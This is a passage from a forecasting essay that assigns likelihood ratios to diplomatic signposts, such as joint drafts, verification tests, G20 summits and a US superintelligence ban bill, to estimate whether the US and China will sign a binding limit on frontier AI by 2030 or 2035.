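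Likelihood ratios also depend on the deadline. In the staged model, if formal talks opened at the start of 2027, the chance of a signed agreement by the end of 2030 would rise from today's 6% to 33%, a likelihood ratio of about 8. The chance of one by the end of 2035 would rise from 20% to 33%, a ratio of only 2, because in the model, talks are already likely to begin before then.

### How informative each signpost is

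The ratios in this table are based on judgement. They apply to a binding US-Chinese limit on frontier AI signed by the end of 2035, and the last column starts from an illustrative probability of 10%.

| Signpost | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments publish a joint draft with specific limits | 8 | 47% |
| They test verification methods at each other's sites | 6 | 40% |
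| They publish a mandate to negotiate limits | 4 | 31% |
| The US passes a law limiting the training of frontier models | 2 | 18% |
| They agree which AI incidents they must report to each other | 1.3 | 13% |
| They hold another dialogue session or issue another summit statement | 1.1 | 11% |
| Scientists call for a treaty, or a known supporter gives a speech | 1.0 | 10% |
| The US tightens export controls on chips | 0.9 | 9% |
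| The White House rejects global rules again | 0.9 | 9% |
| The US-Chinese AI dialogue breaks down | 0.5 | 5% |

A joint draft by the two governments ranks first because they would already have settled what to limit and roughly by how much. The draft has to be their own, because campaigners have already published complete treaty texts that bind nobody. Even with a joint draft, failure would be slightly more likely than success. Negotiators of the plastics treaty have worked through several drafts without reaching an agreement.

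Verification tests rank above a mandate because a government takes a real risk by letting a rival's technicians into its data centres, whereas it loses nothing by agreeing to negotiate. A government with no interest in a treaty would probably refuse such a test. A good Cold War precedent is the 1988 experiment in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. The two governments then agreed on new verification rules for a 1974 treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests, which entered into force in 1990. A test between universities or companies would be much weaker evidence, because neither government would have risked anything.

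The figure for a mandate depends partly on how often talks fail. If half of them fail and some of the rest take too long, a mandate can't raise the estimate much above a third, whatever the starting point. Some mandates, such as the one on fissile material, don't lead to talks at all. A mandate from many states without the United States would warrant a much lower ratio than one from the United States and China together.

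The lack of a mandate only gradually becomes strong evidence against an agreement. If no talks have opened by the end of 2028, the staged model's estimate for 2030 falls from 6% to about 2%, but its estimate for 2035 falls only from 20% to 16%.

A domestic law could help a treaty, because a country that already licenses large training runs has the staff, definitions and data it would need to keep an international promise. A law could also replace a treaty by convincing voters that the government had dealt with the problem. Domestic rules can also be temporary, as President Biden's reporting rule was. A ratio of 2 seems about right for a law that limits training, and a ratio closer to 1 for a law that only requires paperwork.

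Voluntary promises are weaker evidence still. In September 2026, Trump and a group of AI company leaders signed an accord that includes internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Treaty inspectors might one day build on the external reviews, but a president who thinks companies can police themselves has less reason to want inspectors.

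Calls by scientists rank lowest among the positive signposts because they happen so often. Scientists made prominent ones in 2015, in 2023 and twice in 2025, and would probably make another in the next few years whether or not a treaty was coming. Speeches by the UN secretary-general have the same problem.

### Signs against an agreement

Forecasters already expect Trump to reject global rules, so lowering the estimate after each rejection would count the same fact repeatedly. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported one such rejection on October 2, less than a week after the US and Chinese governments announced their dialogue and incident channel.

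Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, found Trump's position at odds even with Xi's. If Trump reversed that position and called for binding limits, the speech could deserve a ratio of about 3, while the same speech from Xi would barely change the estimate. The speech would have to come from Trump himself, because a remark by one official may not reflect American policy. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, reported that the administration is divided over AI.

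The effect of export controls on the estimate is harder to judge. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen summit. AsiaOne reported that the new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Analysts thought the curbs would test a fragile détente, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). But the summit went ahead, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a brief hug and upbeat talks.

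The ratio for chip controls is slightly below 1 because they show that the United States still hopes to stay ahead by holding China back. But such controls don't rule out a deal. Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, including while they negotiated arms control treaties with it. Chip controls could even help a deal by giving the United States something to trade away.

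A breakdown of the dialogue would be the worst of these signs, but it would not be decisive. The START talks recovered from the Soviet walkout of 1983. A breakdown should lower the estimate more for an agreement by 2030 than for a later one, because there would be little time to recover.

### Why the ratios can't simply be multiplied

Diplomatic signposts are almost never independent, so multiplying their ratios usually overstates the evidence. Five independent signposts, each with a ratio of 2, would together raise a 10% estimate to 78%. But when two presidents decide to improve relations, they may hold a summit, restart a dialogue, extend a trade truce and praise each other's AI policies within a few weeks. After the first of these, the others are much less surprising, so the four together might justify a ratio of 2 instead of 16.

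Forecasters can avoid this mistake by asking, before each update, how likely the new event was given everything already known. A joint draft that follows a mandate should get a much smaller ratio than the 8 in the table, because part of that 8 comes from the mandate that must have preceded it.

### The staged route to a halt on superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt to AI progress that could last for decades. They accept that the political will for it doesn't exist yet, so they suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency, which governments might accept sooner, and building up to the full agreement in stages. They argue that arms control has usually developed this way.

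The final agreement is extremely demanding. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². The ban would cover runs only a quarter as large as the one that produced DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge.

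Some parts of this agreement need other parts to be in place first, which suggests an order for forecasters to watch:

1. The two governments build confidence and become more open with each other about AI.
2. They locate existing AI chips and track new ones as factories make them.
3. Inspectors monitor what the chips are doing, at first with continuing physical access.
4. States ban large training runs and research that leads toward superintelligence.
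5. The coalition puts pressure on countries outside it, with export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

Inspectors can't check a chip that nobody has found, so the second step has to come before the third. States could formally agree to the fourth step earlier, since they have sometimes agreed to bans they couldn't verify, as they did with biological weapons.

The incident channel counts as the first step at most. That step is weak evidence that an agreement is coming, because the two countries could talk for 20 years and limit nothing. The second step, disclosing where their chips are, would be much stronger evidence, because a country that does so also shows a rival what it would have to bomb. If neither government has started disclosing locations by the end of 2028, a verified halt by 2030 will be close to impossible, even if the dialogue is going well.

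People who disagree with Scher and colleagues would watch for different precursors. Those who want governments to license AI companies would expect national laws first and an international agreement linking them later. Daniel Kokotajlo has moved toward this order. Supporters of a joint international AI project would look for a shared budget and a site. People who favour building defences against AI attacks might not expect any treaty limiting AI development.

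Others want the United States to race ahead while slowing its opponents. They see tighter chip controls as an early step, and an agreement might follow once China had no hope of catching up. On that view, the ratio for export controls should be above 1.

Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, including the regulators who would issue licences, and that defending against some AI-enabled weapons may be too difficult. They also argue that waiting would let more chips spread and might give governments time to build secret facilities. These are reasons to prefer their route, but a forecast depends on which route governments will take. Starting with national laws seems more likely, since one government can do it alone. So far there is little evidence either way, because an incident channel is a natural first step on almost any route.

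### Tests with dates

Four events in the next year or so could change the estimate. Two are G20 summits, for which officials have set dates. The other two have suggested cut-offs of June 2027 and the end of 2027.

| Event | By when | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 summit in Miami | December 15, 2026 | Trump and Xi announce talks on limits, or publish their military understanding in matching words | The trade truce collapses and ends the AI dialogue too |
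| Next US-Chinese AI dialogue session | End of June 2027 | Agreed reporting thresholds, or plans for a joint verification test | No session takes place |
| Manchester Compact | G20 summit, November 2027 | The US and China both accept independent checks on developers, or agree to negotiate a treaty | The US or China refuses to join |
| US bill to ban superintelligence | End of 2027 | Either chamber passes a ban with votes from both parties | A large bipartisan majority votes it down |

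### The Miami summit and the next dialogue session

G20 leaders will meet at Trump National Doral on December 14 and 15 (Ceballos, 2026, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*). AI is on the agenda, but mostly as something to promote. One of the summit's three themes is "supporting super intelligence and digital innovation that benefits everyone" (Global Governance Media, 2026, *G20 USA The Miami Summit*). A declaration that praises AI's benefits and mentions its risks should not change the estimate.

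The meeting between Trump and Xi matters more. Sources cited in July in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) said that the United States had hollowed out the G20 agenda and saw Miami as a backdrop for the two leaders. If both governments published their understanding on military AI, the ratio should be perhaps 1.3. Publication would show that they can agree on wording, but the understanding would limit how armies use AI, not how companies develop it.

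The leaders also have to deal with tariffs and the trade truce, which AsiaOne reported were still unresolved after Shenzhen. The two countries held their first AI dialogue session within their trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so the AI talks could easily stop if the trade talks broke down. Giving the AI dialogue its own delegations, including people from technology and defence ministries, would be a small sign that it can survive a trade dispute.

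It isn't clear whether the last session of the US-China AI dialogue took place, or when the next one will be. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two governments planned an exchange for November. By November 17 they hadn't announced a date separate from the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes. The leaders may have counted their own meeting as the exchange, so a missing announcement in November isn't much of a warning, but half a year with no session would be a stronger one. Official AI talks between the two countries have stopped before. A May 2024 meeting in Geneva had no second round under President Biden.

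If officials do meet, the most useful sign would be an agreed definition of an incident, which the channel still lacks. Negotiators who can't agree on that would find it very hard to agree on what counts as a prohibited training run. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might start with exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Either step would be modest progress.

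### The Manchester Compact

Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four principles:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
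- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

None of these principles limits the training of frontier models. The first comes closest, because a strict rule about human control could forbid AI that improves itself without human direction, which is Burnham's main worry. The third concerns checks on companies. Those checks alone would not let China or the United States verify that the other was keeping a promise, though the same experts and methods could later help with that.

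The British government has not said what legal form the Compact would take. G20 declarations are political commitments, so the most likely result is a non-binding text. The G20 also produces such texts very reliably, and adopted one in Johannesburg in 2025 even though the United States boycotted the summit. A Manchester declaration that repeats the four principles would therefore justify a ratio of only about 1.1.

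Neither the US nor China seems to have responded publicly to the Compact yet. China could probably accept the Compact's central principle, which is close to Xi's position. The American position is less promising, because Trump has called warnings of an existential threat from AI a "HOAX". *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an "honest broker" with ties to the US, China and the EU, and planned to assure Trump that Britain's approach was measured.

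The G20 works by consensus, so the United States would probably try to weaken the text, as it and Russia did at the Geneva weapons conference. The third principle is the one to track across drafts. If the final version says that developers "should consider" outside reviews, the estimate should barely move. If both Washington and Beijing accept that named independent bodies must be able to test frontier models before release, a likelihood ratio of about 2 would be reasonable, which would raise a 10% estimate to 18%. An American refusal to sign should lower the estimate only slightly, because forecasters would half expect it after the United States declined to sign the Paris summit statement in 2025. A Chinese refusal would be more surprising and should lower it more.

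Two events before the Miami summit will offer clues. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of new international standards. Senior G20 officials will try to settle their remaining disagreements from December 10 to 12, according to The Miami Focal's *Doral Prepares for Final Sherpa Meeting Ahead of G20 Leaders' Summit* (2026). If the Miami declaration mentions the British standards, the American hosts must at least have tolerated them.

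Burnham thinks waiting for the November 2027 summit would be too slow, according to Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A smaller group could therefore reach an agreement before then, but it would do little to limit frontier AI unless the group included the United States. Britain is putting an international agreement ahead of dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it will probably negotiate without a law of its own for others to copy.

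### The US bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

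The bill will almost certainly expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Its expiry should not lower the estimate, because most bills expire this way and nobody expected this one to pass in four months. Its introduction gave little reason to raise the estimate either, because a single member can introduce a bill and Sanders was already a critic of the AI industry. The same goes for his early December speech calling AI a national emergency.

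The next Congress will be a better test. Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority there, according to Reason. This ban is close to Burnham's concern and would be easier to support than a pause on all advanced development. Hearings would be weak evidence, since committees hold many that lead to no legislation. A vote by a full chamber would be much more informative, particularly in the Senate, because it would show how far a treaty is from the 67 votes it would need. If 60 senators from both parties supported the narrower ban by the end of 2027, that would justify a ratio of 2 or 3, even if the president vetoed it.

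A ban that applied only to American companies might still make a treaty harder to get. China would have less reason to offer anything in return for restraint that the United States had already adopted, and opponents in Congress would argue that the law was giving China the lead. The version most helpful to a treaty would take effect only once China adopted equivalent rules. That law would amount to an offer to China, and China's response would be stronger evidence about the chances of a treaty than the vote in Congress.
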